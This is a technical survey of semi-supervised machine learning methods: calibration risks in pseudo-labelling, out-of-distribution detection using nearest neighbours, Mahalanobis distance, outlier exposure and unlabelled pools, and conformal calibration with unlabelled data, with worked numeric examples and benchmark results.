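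Checking calibration at high confidence also takes many labels. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of selected pseudo-labels are wrong, the user needs 59 held-out examples above the threshold, all classified correctly. Showing that fewer than 1% are wrong takes 299. These labels can't also be used for training, and a user with 200 labels in total doesn't have enough for the 1% limit. *GUESS* (2024) mentions earlier work that keeps a set of plausible probability distributions for each pseudo-label to reduce calibration error.

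Seedat and colleagues filter examples using the model's predictions during training. Their method, DIPS, uses the same quantities as *Data-IQ*, calculated from P, the probability the model gives an example's label at each point in training. DIPS keeps an example if the average of P is high and the average of P(1 − P) is low. It tests human labels as well as pseudo-labels and repeats the test in every round, so it can remove a bad pseudo-label that it accepted earlier.

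In a simulation with 100 labels, about 30% of them wrong, and 900 unlabelled points, ordinary pseudo-labelling barely improved on training with the labels alone. DIPS improved on both by around 20%. On real tabular data, two pseudo-labelling methods needed 60–70% fewer labels with DIPS to reach the same accuracy. On photographs with 1,000 labels, including real annotator mistakes, DIPS raised FixMatch's accuracy from 82.6% to 85.2%.

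All these gains are in accuracy, and the same filter could make confidence worse because it cannot distinguish a wrong label from a correct but unusual one. For the one healthy patient among the ten labelled scans above, the model gives the correct label "healthy" a probability of about 0.1 throughout training, so DIPS would discard that label as harmful. The training set would then contain no evidence that such patients are sometimes healthy.

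*USE* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) filters the unlabelled pool before the loop starts, and is designed mainly for pools that contain unfamiliar inputs. It trains a model on the labelled data and computes the entropy of the model's prediction for each unlabelled input. Entropy is zero when the prediction puts all the probability on one class and highest when all classes are equally likely. USE then finds the level at which entropies become rarer than they would be if they were spread evenly over the whole range, and discards every input above that level.

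Chen and colleagues tested six methods on CIFAR-100. The table shows each method's accuracy with 200 labels, first for an unlabelled pool from the same source as the labels and then averaged over pools with 0% to 80% house numbers mixed in. Training on the 200 labels alone gave 64.7% accuracy.

| Method | Same source | Same source, with USE | House numbers mixed in | House numbers mixed in, with USE |
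|---|---|---|---|---|
| MixMatch | 63.4% | 66.2% | 54.3% | 66.0% |
| FixMatch | 67.5% | 66.6% | 67.8% | 66.9% |
| UDA | 71.3% | 73.2% | 71.6% | 70.3% |

MixMatch did worse than training on the labels alone, even when the pool was clean. The filter helped MixMatch most, because MixMatch has no confidence threshold of its own, and slightly hurt FixMatch, which has one. With 1,000 labels, where the filtering model was better, USE raised the average accuracy of all six methods. On restaurant and shop reviews, USE changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. Differences that small mean little, because two runs of plain pseudo-labelling on the clean pool differed by half a percentage point.

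USE relies on the first model's confidence, so it keeps inputs that the model gets confidently wrong. It also removes difficult inputs that come from the right source, so the remaining pool makes the task look easier than it is. Like DIPS, it therefore needs a separate calibration check.

### Spreading labels over a graph

Label spreading keeps disagreement between labels instead of rounding it away. Klees, Riedlinger and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Label Spreading*, estimate for each image how people's answers would divide among the classes:

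1. Turn each image into a short list of numbers with a pretrained encoder, and link it to its 20 nearest neighbours.
2. Pick images at random and ask one person to label each.
3. Spread each answer along the links, multiplying its weight by a factor α below 1 at every step.
4. For each image, divide the weight that has arrived for each class by the total weight.

If an image receives a weight of 0.9 for "cat" and 0.3 for "dog", its estimate is 75% cat. The total weight, 1.2, serves as the number of answers when calculating a confidence interval, which is wide for images far from any labelled image. Early estimates can still be overconfident, because a single answer of "cat" makes the estimate 100% cat for every image that receives weight from it.

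Klees and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the true proportions. The proof assumes that class probabilities change smoothly with the d numbers that describe an image, and that images are neither too sparse nor too dense anywhere in the region they occupy. As the number of images n grows, the links must get shorter and α must approach 1 as 1 − n^(−1/(d+1)). (The paper omits the minus sign in the exponent, which would make α negative.) Making all n estimates accurate with high probability then takes on the order of n^(1 − 1/(2(d+1))) × log n answers.

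This grows more slowly than n, so the number of answers per image approaches zero as n grows. But with the 20 numbers per image that they use, and ignoring constants, the bound still requires about ten answers per image for a million images, and it requires less than one only when there are more than 10⁹⁹ images. The theorem shows that the method is sound in principle, but the evidence that it saves labels has to come from experiments.

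The experiments used one answer for every ten images. On CIFAR-10-H, which has about 50 people's answers for each of 10,000 photographs, the typical error in a class probability was 0.109 with the graph. Weighting labels by distance, without a graph, gave 0.110. The graph made more difference on an artificial dataset of two interlocking crescents, where the label nearest to a point often belongs to the other crescent.

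Klees and colleagues also tested CLIP, a model pretrained on images with captions, without giving it any labels. Its error on the same photographs was 0.111, almost as low as that of label spreading. But on handwritten digits its error was 0.289, against 0.054 for label spreading. Giving each of the ten digits a probability of 10% would give an error of about 0.3 if the true answers are nearly certain. A pretrained model's probabilities can therefore be good for one kind of image and nearly worthless for another, and some labels are needed to tell which is the case.

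### When unlabelled data can help

*Minimax Lower Bounds for Realizable Transductive Classification* (2016) also shows that, without an assumption linking inputs to labels, no semi-supervised method can improve on supervised learning in the worst case. *Can semi-supervised learning use all the data effectively?* (Țifrea, Yüce and colleagues, 2023) studies a case where this link is very favourable. Each class is a round Gaussian cloud of points in d dimensions, with centres at β and −β. The length of β, written s, determines how far apart the clouds are.

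A learner can estimate β from n_l labelled points, or it can find the two clouds from n_u unlabelled points and use a few labels only to identify which class each cloud represents. The table gives the lowest achievable worst-case error in β for s up to 1, leaving out constants and logarithms.

| Data used to find the boundary | Error in β |
|---|---|
| Labelled only | √(d / n_l) |
| Unlabelled only | √(d / (s²n_u)) |
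| Both | √(d / (n_l + s²n_u)) |

An unlabelled point is therefore worth about s² labelled ones. With s = 0.5, 10,000 unlabelled points are worth 2,500 labels, and adding 100 real labels makes little difference. With s = 0.05, they are worth only 25, so the 100 real labels provide most of the information. The sum n_l + s²n_u is never more than twice its larger term. Using both kinds of data can therefore reduce the error by a constant factor, but it can't make the error shrink at a faster rate than the better of the two separate approaches.

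This matters for confidence as well as accuracy, because in this model the log-odds of the first class at a point x are 2β·x. An estimate of β that is too long makes every prediction overconfident, even if it points in the right direction and so classifies points as accurately as possible.

An improvement by a constant factor can still be useful. Țifrea and colleagues found that a weighted average of the labelled and unlabelled estimates beat both in simulations with 20 labels and 2,000 unlabelled points. The gain was largest at moderate s, where neither source dominates. In tests on ten real datasets, the average could also beat both estimates. The proof covers only two round clouds of equal size, and it is not known whether other distributions allow a faster rate.

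### Testing for harm to calibration

The clearest sign of trouble is average confidence that rises from round to round while accuracy on held-out labels stays flat. Another is that the class frequencies among the pseudo-labels drift away from those in a random labelled sample. In the example of the 1,000 similar scans, confidence rose from 0.9 to 0.999 while accuracy stayed at 90%. The Brier score would rise only from 0.09 to 0.10, but the logarithmic score would more than double, from 0.33 to 0.69. The logarithmic score is better for detecting this problem because it penalises confident errors heavily.

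A proper test compares training with and without the unlabelled data:

1. Before any training, set aside a random sample of labelled examples. Keep their inputs out of the unlabelled pool, and don't use them to choose thresholds or stopping points.
2. Train the same network twice, once on the labels alone and once with the unlabelled data.
3. On the held-out sample, compare average confidence with accuracy for each network, and compare their logarithmic scores.
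4. Repeat the comparison for the inputs whose pseudo-labels would have passed the threshold, since the loop does most of its damage there.

With 200 held-out labels and an accuracy of 90%, the measured accuracy has a standard error of about two percentage points, so the test will easily detect overconfidence of ten points but rarely detect overconfidence of two. Unlike ECE, the difference between average confidence and accuracy is not biased upwards in small samples, but overconfidence on some inputs can cancel out underconfidence on others.

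Calibrating by cross-validation requires rerunning the whole pseudo-labelling loop for every fold. If the pseudo-labels come from a model trained on all the labels, they carry information about the left-out examples, and the errors on those examples will be too small.

Split conformal prediction on fresh labels still gives 90% coverage after pseudo-labelling, because the guarantee holds for any model. Recalibrating the probabilities works less well. If 90% of one kind of scan and 99.9% of another show illness, repeated pseudo-labelling can raise the model's probability for both to 0.999, and no adjustment of the output can then separate them. The first-round model is therefore worth keeping, because its probabilities still distinguish the two.

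## Recognising unfamiliar inputs with stored training examples and unlabelled data

A network that diagnoses chest scans will output a diagnosis even for a knee scan, often with high confidence. Its probabilities must add up to 1 over the diseases in its training data, so it cannot answer "none of these". It can even become more confident as inputs get further from the training data. In the earlier model of two round clouds, the log-odds of the first class are 2β·x, so a point ten times as far from the origin in the same direction has ten times the log-odds, even though no training point lies near it.

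Detectors of unfamiliar inputs therefore compute a separate warning score. Setting its threshold requires only unlabelled familiar inputs. If a hospital sorts the scores of 99 held-out chest scans and uses the 95th smallest as the threshold, at most 5% of new chest scans will trigger a false alarm on average, by the same ranking argument as in split conformal prediction. The argument doesn't limit how many knee scans the detector misses, because unfamiliar inputs can come from any distribution.

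Most papers report the share of unfamiliar inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of familiar ones, which we call the miss rate. Others set the threshold to catch 95% of unfamiliar inputs and report the false-alarm rate, the share of familiar inputs flagged. A score that doesn't separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs has a rate of 95% on either measure. Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms if unfamiliar inputs are rare. If 100 of 10,000 scans are unfamiliar, a detector with a miss rate of 30% raises 70 correct alarms and 495 false ones.

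### Distance to the nearest training examples

The simplest score is the distance from the new input to the training examples. Distances between raw pixels mean little, so Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, measure distance between features, the numbers that enter the network's last layer:

1. Compute the features φ(x) of every training image, divide them by their length to get z = φ(x)/‖φ(x)‖, and store the result.
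2. Do the same for the new image.
3. Use the distance to the k-th nearest stored vector, r_k(z) = ‖z − z₍k₎‖, as the warning score.

Suppose a network has only two features, there are three stored images, and k = 2.

| Image | Features | Scaled to length 1 | Score without scaling | Score with scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored A | (6, 8) | (0.60, 0.80) | | |
| Stored B | (16, 12) | (0.80, 0.60) | | |
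| Stored C | (5, 12) | (0.38, 0.92) | | |
| New, familiar | (24, 18) | (0.80, 0.60) | 19.9 | 0.28 |
| New, unfamiliar | (3, 0) | (1.00, 0.00) | 12.2 | 0.89 |

Without scaling, the unfamiliar image gets the lower score because its feature vector is short and so is never very far from anything. Familiar images tend to have longer feature vectors in real networks too. On ImageNet, scaling lowered the miss rate of Sun and colleagues' method by 61 percentage points.

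One test used a network trained on the 50,000 labelled photographs of CIFAR-10 and five collections of unfamiliar images. The method using stored training images had an average miss rate of 29.2%, compared with 57.7% when the warning score was based only on a low top probability. A different training loss, which pulls images of the same class together in feature space, reduced the miss rate to 11.1%. On ImageNet, with this loss, the miss rate was 38.5% with all the training images stored and 39.2% with a random 1% of them, so storage is rarely an obstacle.

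The stored examples don't need labels. A hospital with 200 labelled scans could also store its unlabelled chest scans, but any knee scans mixed in with them would make new knee scans look familiar. A larger k gives some protection. If the pool contains 20 knee scans and k is 50, the 50th nearest neighbour of a new knee scan is still a chest scan.

### Density within each class

The Mahalanobis distance summarises the training set instead of storing it. It uses the average feature vector μ_c of each class and one covariance matrix Σ, which describes how features vary around their class averages. The score is the squared distance to the nearest class,

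min over c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c).

The matrix Σ⁻¹ scales distances relative to the features' normal variation. If two independent features have standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.5, a deviation of 0.5 in the first adds 25 to the score, while the same deviation in the second adds 1.

Deep deterministic uncertainty gives each class its own covariance matrix Σ_c and scores an input by the negative log density of the whole mixture, −log Σ_c π_c N(z; μ_c, Σ_c). Here the first Σ_c is a sum over classes, π_c is the share of class c and N is the bell-shaped density. Both methods work poorly with few labels. With 2,048 features and 200 labelled scans, the estimated covariance matrix has no inverse, so the user must first simplify it or reduce the number of features.

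In Sun and colleagues' ImageNet test with an ordinary network, the Mahalanobis distance had a miss rate of 87.4%, compared with 54.7% for nearest neighbours. That ranking has since changed, largely because later versions of the Mahalanobis distance also scale the features to length 1. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 detectors on eight networks, and these scaled versions had the lowest miss rate on six.

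### When features hide the difference

All of these scores fail if the network gives an unfamiliar input the same features as a familiar one. For example, a network that tells cats from dogs by the shape of their ears may give a fox the same features as a dog. Ordinary training does not prevent this feature collapse, because the network only has to keep the differences that separate the classes it was trained on.

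Deep deterministic uncertainty addresses the problem by limiting how much the network can shrink distances between inputs. Many networks consist of blocks that add a correction g(x) to their input x. If two inputs are a distance d apart and g can change by at most cd between them, with c below 1, the block's outputs are at least (1 − c)d apart. The guarantee weakens quickly with depth, since ten blocks with c = 0.5 are guaranteed to preserve only about 0.1% of the original distance. It also doesn't cover layers that shrink the image, and it concerns the pixel-by-pixel distance between images, which may be small if a new disease changes only a few pixels of a scan.

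Better features are probably the more useful remedy. On CIFAR-10, the loss that pulled examples of the same class together cut the nearest-neighbour method's miss rate by more than half, without changing how the score was calculated.

### Describing an input relative to an anchor

Training examples can also serve as reference points. Thiagarajan, Narayanaswamy and colleagues (2022), in *Single Model Uncertainty Estimation via Stochastic Data Centering*, train one network to predict the same label from many descriptions of an input:

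1. For each training input x, pick a random training input c, called the anchor.
2. Give the network the pair [c, x − c] and train it to predict the label of x.
3. For a new input, make K predictions with different anchors. Their mean, μ = (1/K) Σ f([c_k, x − c_k]), is the final prediction, and their standard deviation, √(Σ (f([c_k, x − c_k]) − μ)² / (K − 1)), is the warning score.

The nine houses from the section on cross-validation have floor areas from 50 to 135 m², so the network is never trained on a difference above 85 m². A new house of 400 m² differs from every anchor by at least 265 m². Training hasn't made the predictions agree for differences that large, so they will probably vary from anchor to anchor.

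However, predictions made with different anchors don't have to differ on unfamiliar inputs. A network that learned to add the two parts of the pair back together would make the same prediction with every anchor, even for a house of 400 m², so nothing would show that the input was unfamiliar. Thiagarajan and colleagues argue from the theory of very wide networks that shifting the inputs changes the function a network learns. This explains why predictions vary with the anchor, but it does not guarantee that they vary most on unfamiliar inputs.

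In the main test, a network trained on ImageNet had to tell ordinary photographs from heavily blurred ones. With ten anchors, a blurred photograph got the higher score 97.5% of the time, compared with 95.5% for an ensemble of separately trained networks. The network classified images as accurately as a standard network. Blurred photographs still show the same kinds of object, though, so the result is better evidence of sensitivity to image quality than of the ability to recognise new classes.

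### Training on known outliers

So far the detector has seen only familiar inputs. Outlier exposure adds a large collection of other inputs and trains the classifier to be unsure about them. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, minimise

average of −log f_y(x) over labelled examples + λ × average of −(1/C) Σ_c log f_c(x′) over outliers x′,

where f_c is the probability of class c and C is the number of classes. The first term is the usual training loss. The second is lowest when an outlier gets equal probabilities for all classes. With ten classes, it is 2.30 for equal probabilities and 4.15 if one class gets 0.91 and the others 0.01 each. After training, a low top probability works much better as a warning score.

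Hendrycks and colleagues took their outliers for CIFAR-10 from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small web photographs, after removing any that were also in CIFAR. They used about 1% of the collection, and 50,000 images would have worked almost as well. They then tested the network on other collections it had not seen. The average false-alarm rate fell from 34.9% to 9.5% for CIFAR-10 and from 62.7% to 38.5% for CIFAR-100.

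The choice of training outliers mattered a great deal. Familiar images with added noise did not help in detecting new kinds of outlier, because the network memorised the noise pattern. Images from a generative network were much less useful than real ones. A CIFAR-100 classifier hardly improved when its training outliers were CIFAR-10 images.

### Learning from mixed data gathered in use

Unlabelled inputs are easy to collect once a classifier is deployed, and they include the unfamiliar inputs it receives in use. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a comparison of detectors on plant disease photographs, describes access to such inputs as the most realistic assumption among the methods it covers. But most of these inputs are familiar, and nobody has marked the unfamiliar ones.

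Outlier exposure works poorly with such a pool because it makes the network underconfident on familiar inputs. Suppose 90% of the pool is familiar, λ is 0.5 and there are 100 classes. For a familiar image whose class is certain, the first term of the loss pushes the probability of that class towards 1, while the second, with weight 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, pushes all the class probabilities towards equality. The total loss is lowest when the correct class has a probability of (1 + 0.45/100)/1.45, or about 0.69.

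Katz-Samuels, Nakhleh and colleagues (2022), in *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats*, avoid this with a constrained objective. The detector should accept as little of the pool as possible, provided that it still accepts nearly all the labelled examples. With m pool inputs x̃ᵢ and n labelled examples (xⱼ, yⱼ), they

- minimise (1/m) Σ 1{accept x̃ᵢ}
- subject to (1/n) Σ 1{reject xⱼ} ≤ α
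- and (1/n) Σ loss(f(xⱼ), yⱼ) ≤ τ.

Here 1{…} is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The last condition keeps the classifier accurate.

To see why this works, suppose 10% of the pool is unfamiliar and the detector accepts 95% of familiar inputs, as α = 0.05 requires. It then accepts 85.5% of the pool if it rejects every unfamiliar input and 95.5% if it accepts them all. Since its acceptance rate on familiar inputs is fixed, it can accept less of the pool only by rejecting more unfamiliar inputs. The gap between the two figures equals the unfamiliar share of the pool, here ten percentage points, so sampling errors matter more when unfamiliar inputs are rarer. Katz-Samuels and colleagues prove an error bound with a term that grows like 1/π, where π is the unfamiliar share.

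For training, they replace the counts with smooth functions of the energy, −log Σ_c exp(s_c(x)), where s_c(x) is the network's score for class c before conversion to a probability. Familiar inputs should have negative energy and unfamiliar ones positive energy.

The training set had 25,000 labelled CIFAR-100 images. The pool combined images from the other 25,000 with outliers, which made up 10% of it. When the test outliers came from the same collection as those in the pool, the average miss rate over five collections was 11.5%, compared with 18.9% for outlier exposure on the same pools. A version that used a separate small network as the detector had a miss rate of 7.8%.

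Du, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, sort the pool before training a detector:

1. Train a classifier on the labelled examples and compute the average gradient ∇̄ of its loss, which shows how the weights would have to change to reduce the loss.
2. For each pool input, compute the gradient gᵢ as if the predicted class were the true label, and subtract ∇̄.
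3. Find the direction v along which these differences are largest overall, and give each input the score τᵢ = ⟨gᵢ − ∇̄, v⟩².
4. Keep the inputs whose score exceeds that of, for example, 95% of the labelled examples.
5. Train a detector to separate the labelled examples from the inputs kept.

The filter does not have to be perfect. In a pool of 9,000 familiar and 1,000 unfamiliar inputs, step 4 keeps about 450 familiar ones. If it also keeps 900 unfamiliar ones, the familiar share falls from 90% to about 33%. On CIFAR-100, Du and colleagues reduced the miss rate from 7.8% to 1.9%.

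Like output probabilities, the filter tends to miss unfamiliar inputs that the classifier labels with near-certainty, because the gradient in step 2 shrinks towards zero as the probability of the predicted class approaches 1.

### Ensembles that disagree on unfamiliar inputs

The networks in an ordinary ensemble may all make the same confident mistake on a new disease. Țifrea, Stavarache and Yang (2020), in *Semi-supervised novelty detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement*, use the unlabelled pool to force different answers:

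1. Start from a classifier trained on the labelled set S.
2. Pick a class c, give every input in the unlabelled pool U the label c, and continue training on S and U together. The objective is the sum of loss(f(x), y) over S plus the sum of loss(f(x), c) over U.
3. Stop when accuracy on held-out labelled examples is highest.
4. Repeat with a different c for each of the K networks.
5. For a new input, compute the average disagreement over all pairs of networks, (2/(K(K−1))) Σ_{i<j} ½‖f_i(x) − f_j(x)‖₁, where f_i(x) is the list of class probabilities from network i. Flag the input if this is above a threshold.

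Early stopping prevents disagreement on familiar inputs. Suppose the pool contains 100 chest scans with ordinary pneumonia, and S contains 1,000 similar scans with the correct label. The network with c = "healthy" is then trained on 1,100 similar scans, 100 of them wrongly labelled. Networks usually learn the majority label first and fit the exceptions much later. For scans of a new disease, S has no similar scans with correct labels, so the network learns the label c for them early. When it starts to fit the wrong labels on familiar scans too, its held-out accuracy falls, which is the signal to stop training.

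Țifrea and colleagues prove this for a two-layer network and clustered data, provided that wrong labels are a limited share of each cluster. When labels are scarce, this condition is a problem because with 200 labelled scans and a million unlabelled ones, for example, the wrong labels would outnumber the correct ones and the networks would disagree on every input. The user would have to train on a small sample of the unlabelled scans or give them less weight. By contrast, in the test of CIFAR-10 against photographs of house numbers, the method had 40,000 labelled images and only 10,000 unlabelled ones, half of them unfamiliar.

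It separated those two collections almost perfectly, but so did several other methods. A harder test treated five classes of CIFAR-10 as familiar and the other five as new. On that test, its false-alarm rate was 43%, compared with 61% for an ordinary ensemble and 59% for outlier exposure. With CIFAR-100 divided the same way, its rate was 59%, compared with 65% for the ordinary ensemble.

### Learning only the outliers in the pool

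The main objection to training on outliers is that the detector may learn to recognise only those outliers. The table shows how much this matters, using miss rates on CIFAR-100 from Katz-Samuels and colleagues' own results. The energy score uses no pool. In the last column, the pool's outliers were assorted web images. Outliers made up 10% of both pools.

| Test outliers | Energy score alone | Pool with the same outliers | Pool with web images |
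|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 85.8% | 0.5% | 71.7% |
| Scenes, resized | 79.5% | 0.4% | 59.3% |
| Scenes, cropped | 35.3% | 0.9% | 15.0% |
| Textures | 79.4% | 17.9% | 61.4% |
| Places | 80.6% | 37.9% | 64.2% |
| Average | 72.1% | 11.5% | 54.3% |

Training on the web images helped with every test set, so the detector learned something general. But most of the improvement disappeared when the outliers changed. The Mahalanobis distance, which uses no pool, had an average miss rate of 59.6%.

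In *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, Lee and Kang (2026) measured the effect for detectors fitted to the outputs of a trained network. They first ran the usual check, fitting each detector on half of an outlier collection and testing it on the other half. They then fitted it on all but one collection and tested it on the one left out. The figures are the percentage chance that an unfamiliar image scores higher than a familiar one.

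| Detector | ImageNet, same collection | ImageNet, new collection | CIFAR-100, same collection | CIFAR-100, new collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not fitted to outliers | 89.1 | 89.1 | 80.8 | 80.8 |
| Linear, 13 summary scores | 92.1 | 90.2 | 85.2 | 80.4 |
| Linear, all features | 98.9 | 91.7 | 94.5 | 74.7 |

On CIFAR-100, the detector that scored best in the usual check did worse on new outliers than one trained without outliers. Detectors did much worse when their inputs revealed which class an image was near, since they could then learn, for instance, that texture photographs tend to fall near certain classes. The number of fitted parameters was not the main cause. The 13 summary scores depend only on the set of distances to the classes, so they do not reveal which class an image is near. Choosing a single constant on a separate outlier collection did no harm.

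One response is to use more varied outliers. When Hendrycks and colleagues exposed a CIFAR-10 classifier to 30 outlier classes instead of ten, their measure of detection quality rose from 78.5% to 85.1%, although further classes added little. Lee and Kang also found that the loss on new collections shrank with each collection they added to the fit, including the last one available.

Another reply is that a pool gathered in use necessarily contains the outliers the detector will face. Țifrea and colleagues imagine a hospital that retrains its detector every week on that week's scans, so that it can learn to flag a new disease from several cases. This is convincing for unfamiliar inputs that recur, but the first case arrives before any pool contains one like it, so it makes sense to run a distance score alongside the trained detector. Anyone who reports a miss rate for the trained detector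 should measure it on a kind of outlier absent from the pool.

### Benchmarks in 2026

Many of the results above come from old networks and small images. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested EVA02-L, a network with 305 million weights that was trained on a much larger image collection before ImageNet. The table shows the lowest miss rate among the 21 detectors on some of the outlier sets.

| Outliers | Lowest miss rate |
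|---|---|
| Plants (iNaturalist) | 1.2% |
| Assorted web photographs (OpenImage-O) | 5.8% |
| Hand-checked new classes (NINCO) | 16.9% |
| Places | 25.3% |
| Mislabelled ImageNet photographs (Fi-ImageNet-1k) | 65.0% |

In 2022, Sun and colleagues' nearest-neighbour score, used with a smaller network called ViT-B/16, missed 7% of the plants and 56% of the places. The newer figures are somewhat optimistic because they use the best detector for each set, and a user would not know in advance which one to choose.

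Rozumnyi and colleagues built Fi-ImageNet-1k, which contains 655 photographs from ImageNet's own validation set that show something outside its 1,000 classes. One shows a Denison barb, a small fish, but ImageNet labels it as an electric ray. The photographs come from the same source as the familiar ones, so a detector can't rely on differences in style. Even the best combination of detector and ImageNet classifier that the researchers tested missed 64.4% of them.

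Rozumnyi and colleagues also tested models that match images with text, which can learn about outliers from words alone. They asked a language model for 20 close relatives of each ImageNet class, then scored each image by the share of its total similarity that fell on ImageNet's class names rather than on the relatives. For SigLIP2-g, the best of these models, this reduced the miss rate from 71.8% to 51.3%. When the list included the correct names of the unfamiliar objects, the miss rate was 6.0%. Most of this model's misses therefore occur because the list lacks the right names, and feature collapse explains few of them.

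## Adding unlabelled inputs to a small calibration set

A conformal threshold set from ten labelled scans often gives coverage far from its target. Thousands of unlabelled scans from the same patient population could make the threshold more stable, but computing their nonconformity scores requires the true labels. A method can either estimate the missing scores or use the unlabelled inputs to correct for an unrepresentative calibration set. Most methods of either kind lose the exact coverage guarantee.

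### Why the model's top label is not enough

The obvious estimate treats the model's most probable class as the true label. That class has the lowest score, so the estimate is too low whenever the model is wrong. This makes the threshold too low and the prediction sets too small. Mazuelas (2025), in *Split Conformal Classification with Unsupervised Calibration*, tried this on nine datasets with a 90% coverage target. Actual coverage ranged from 62% on a dataset of forest cover types to 88% on two datasets of small images.

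Flechsig and Pilz (2025), in *Conformal prediction without knowledge of labeled calibration data*, prove a guarantee for this approach, intended for users who receive a trained model but no labelled data. If the model's accuracy is at least 1 − β, coverage is at least 1 − α − β. This bound also follows because the sets contain the model's top class at least 1 − α of the time, by the usual ranking argument, and that class is wrong at most β of the time. However, reporting the top class alone already gives coverage of at least 1 − β, so the guarantee is weaker than the one a user has without prediction sets.

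The paper's own example has this problem. A random forest used height and weight to sort people into four classes, by sex and by whether their body mass index was above 25. Its accuracy was about 89%, and the prediction sets covered 86.8% of cases when the target was 95%. Calibration without labels required a class to have a probability of at least 0.575 to enter a set, so no set could contain two classes. One woman of normal weight, with an index of 24.9, got a probability of 0.264 for her true class and 0.625 for "overweight woman", so her set contained only the wrong class. Calibration with true labels lowered the threshold to 0.174, which put both classes in her set.

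For regression with absolute errors, the unlabelled inputs contribute nothing. The user has to know an error quantile in advance, for example that 90% of errors in predicted house prices are below £40,000. The method then gives every unlabelled house a score of £40,000, which becomes the threshold.

### Borrowing errors from labelled examples

SemiCP, the method of Zhou and colleagues, also starts from the top class, but adds a correction from a labelled example on which the model was about equally confident:

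1. For each of the n labelled examples, compute the true score S(xⱼ, yⱼ) and the pseudo-score S(xⱼ, ŷⱼ), where ŷⱼ is the model's top class. The difference is the example's bias.
2. For each of the N unlabelled inputs x̃, compute the pseudo-score S(x̃, ŷ) and find the labelled example j with the closest pseudo-score.
3. Estimate the missing score as S(x̃, ŷ) + S(xⱼ, yⱼ) − S(xⱼ, ŷⱼ).
4. Pool the n true scores and N estimated ones, and take the ⌈(n+N+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest as the threshold.

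Suppose a hospital has three labelled scans and scores each class as 1 minus the probability the model gives it. The model classifies scans A and B correctly. For scan C, it gives a wrong class the highest probability, 0.55, and gives the true class 0.25.

| Labelled scan | Pseudo-score | True score | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.30 |

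Six unlabelled scans have these pseudo-scores.

| Pseudo-score | Closest labelled scan | Estimated score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | A | 0.02 |
| 0.10 | A | 0.10 |
| 0.20 | B | 0.20 |
| 0.34 | B | 0.34 |
| 0.40 | C | 0.70 |
| 0.50 | C | 0.80 |

With nine scores and α = 0.1, the threshold is the largest score, 0.80, so a set includes every class with a probability of at least 0.20. Ordinary split conformal prediction would include every class, because three labels are too few for a 90% set. But the result depends almost entirely on scan C. If the model had been right about it, every bias would be zero and the threshold would be 0.50.

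Zhou and colleagues also tried adding the average bias to every pseudo-score. In the example, the average is 0.10, so the six scans would score at most 0.60. Most biases are zero, and averaging obscures the few large ones, which matter most for a 90% threshold. In tests on ImageNet, this version helped with ten labels but soon became worse than ordinary calibration as labels were added. Averaging over several close neighbours produced smaller sets than calibration with all the true labels, a sign that their coverage was too low.

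### Results with SemiCP

On CIFAR-10, with 10 labels and 4,000 unlabelled images, SemiCP reduced the average distance between coverage and the 90% target from 6.4 to 1.1 points, and the average prediction set shrank from 1.6 classes to 1.27. Across ten ImageNet models, with 50 labels and 20,000 unlabelled images, the distance fell from 3.3 to 2.1 points and the average prediction set shrank from 75 classes to 70.3.

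These figures are averages over three nonconformity scores, and the benefit differs greatly between them. The table gives the average distance from the target, in points, with 80 labels. The simple score is 1 minus the probability of the true class. The cumulative score, called APS, adds up the probabilities of all classes from the most probable down to the true one. The last column shows the result of labelling the whole pool.

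| Dataset and score | Labels only | SemiCP | Whole pool labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, simple | 2.64 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-100, simple | 2.68 | 2.57 | 0.69 |
| ImageNet, simple | 2.69 | 2.63 | 0.29 |
| CIFAR-10, cumulative | 2.62 | 0.96 | 0.66 |
| CIFAR-100, cumulative | 2.88 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| ImageNet, cumulative | 2.66 | 1.13 | 0.30 |

With the simple score, SemiCP helped on CIFAR-10 but hardly at all on the two harder datasets, probably because the threshold falls in a different place. The CIFAR-10 model reaches 90% coverage with an average of 0.9 classes per set, so the threshold lies among images that the model classifies correctly, where the pseudo-score equals the true score. On ImageNet, 90% coverage takes about 1.5 classes per set, so the threshold depends on the true scores of misclassified images, and few of the 80 labelled images are misclassified.

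The cumulative score behaves differently because it is close to 1 for an image that the model classifies correctly with near-certainty. Many of the highest scores therefore probably come from very confident, correct predictions, and the model can compute those scores without labels. SemiCP is still unlikely to help if the model is inaccurate. When Zhou and colleagues varied the accuracy of the pseudo-labels on ImageNet, SemiCP did no better than ordinary calibration at low accuracy, and sometimes did worse.

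### What SemiCP's theorems leave open

Zhou and colleagues prove that average coverage is at least 1 − α + ε, where

ε = N/(N+n) × (F(τ) − F̃(τ)).

τ is the threshold, F(τ) is the share of true scores at or below it, and F̃(τ) is the same share for estimated scores. If 90% of estimated scores but only 86% of true scores are at or below the threshold, ε is about −4 points. Adding more unlabelled inputs does not remove this error, because it moves the factor N/(N+n) closer to 1.

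F(τ) is also the coverage, so when N is large, the bound reduces to F̃(τ) ≥ 1 − α, which is true simply because of how step 4 chooses the threshold. The bound gives no information about coverage without a limit on the difference between F and F̃. A further theorem provides a limit that tightens as labels are added, but it depends on how smoothly the scores are distributed, which a user with ten labels can't check. The method therefore loses the finite-sample guarantee of split conformal prediction.

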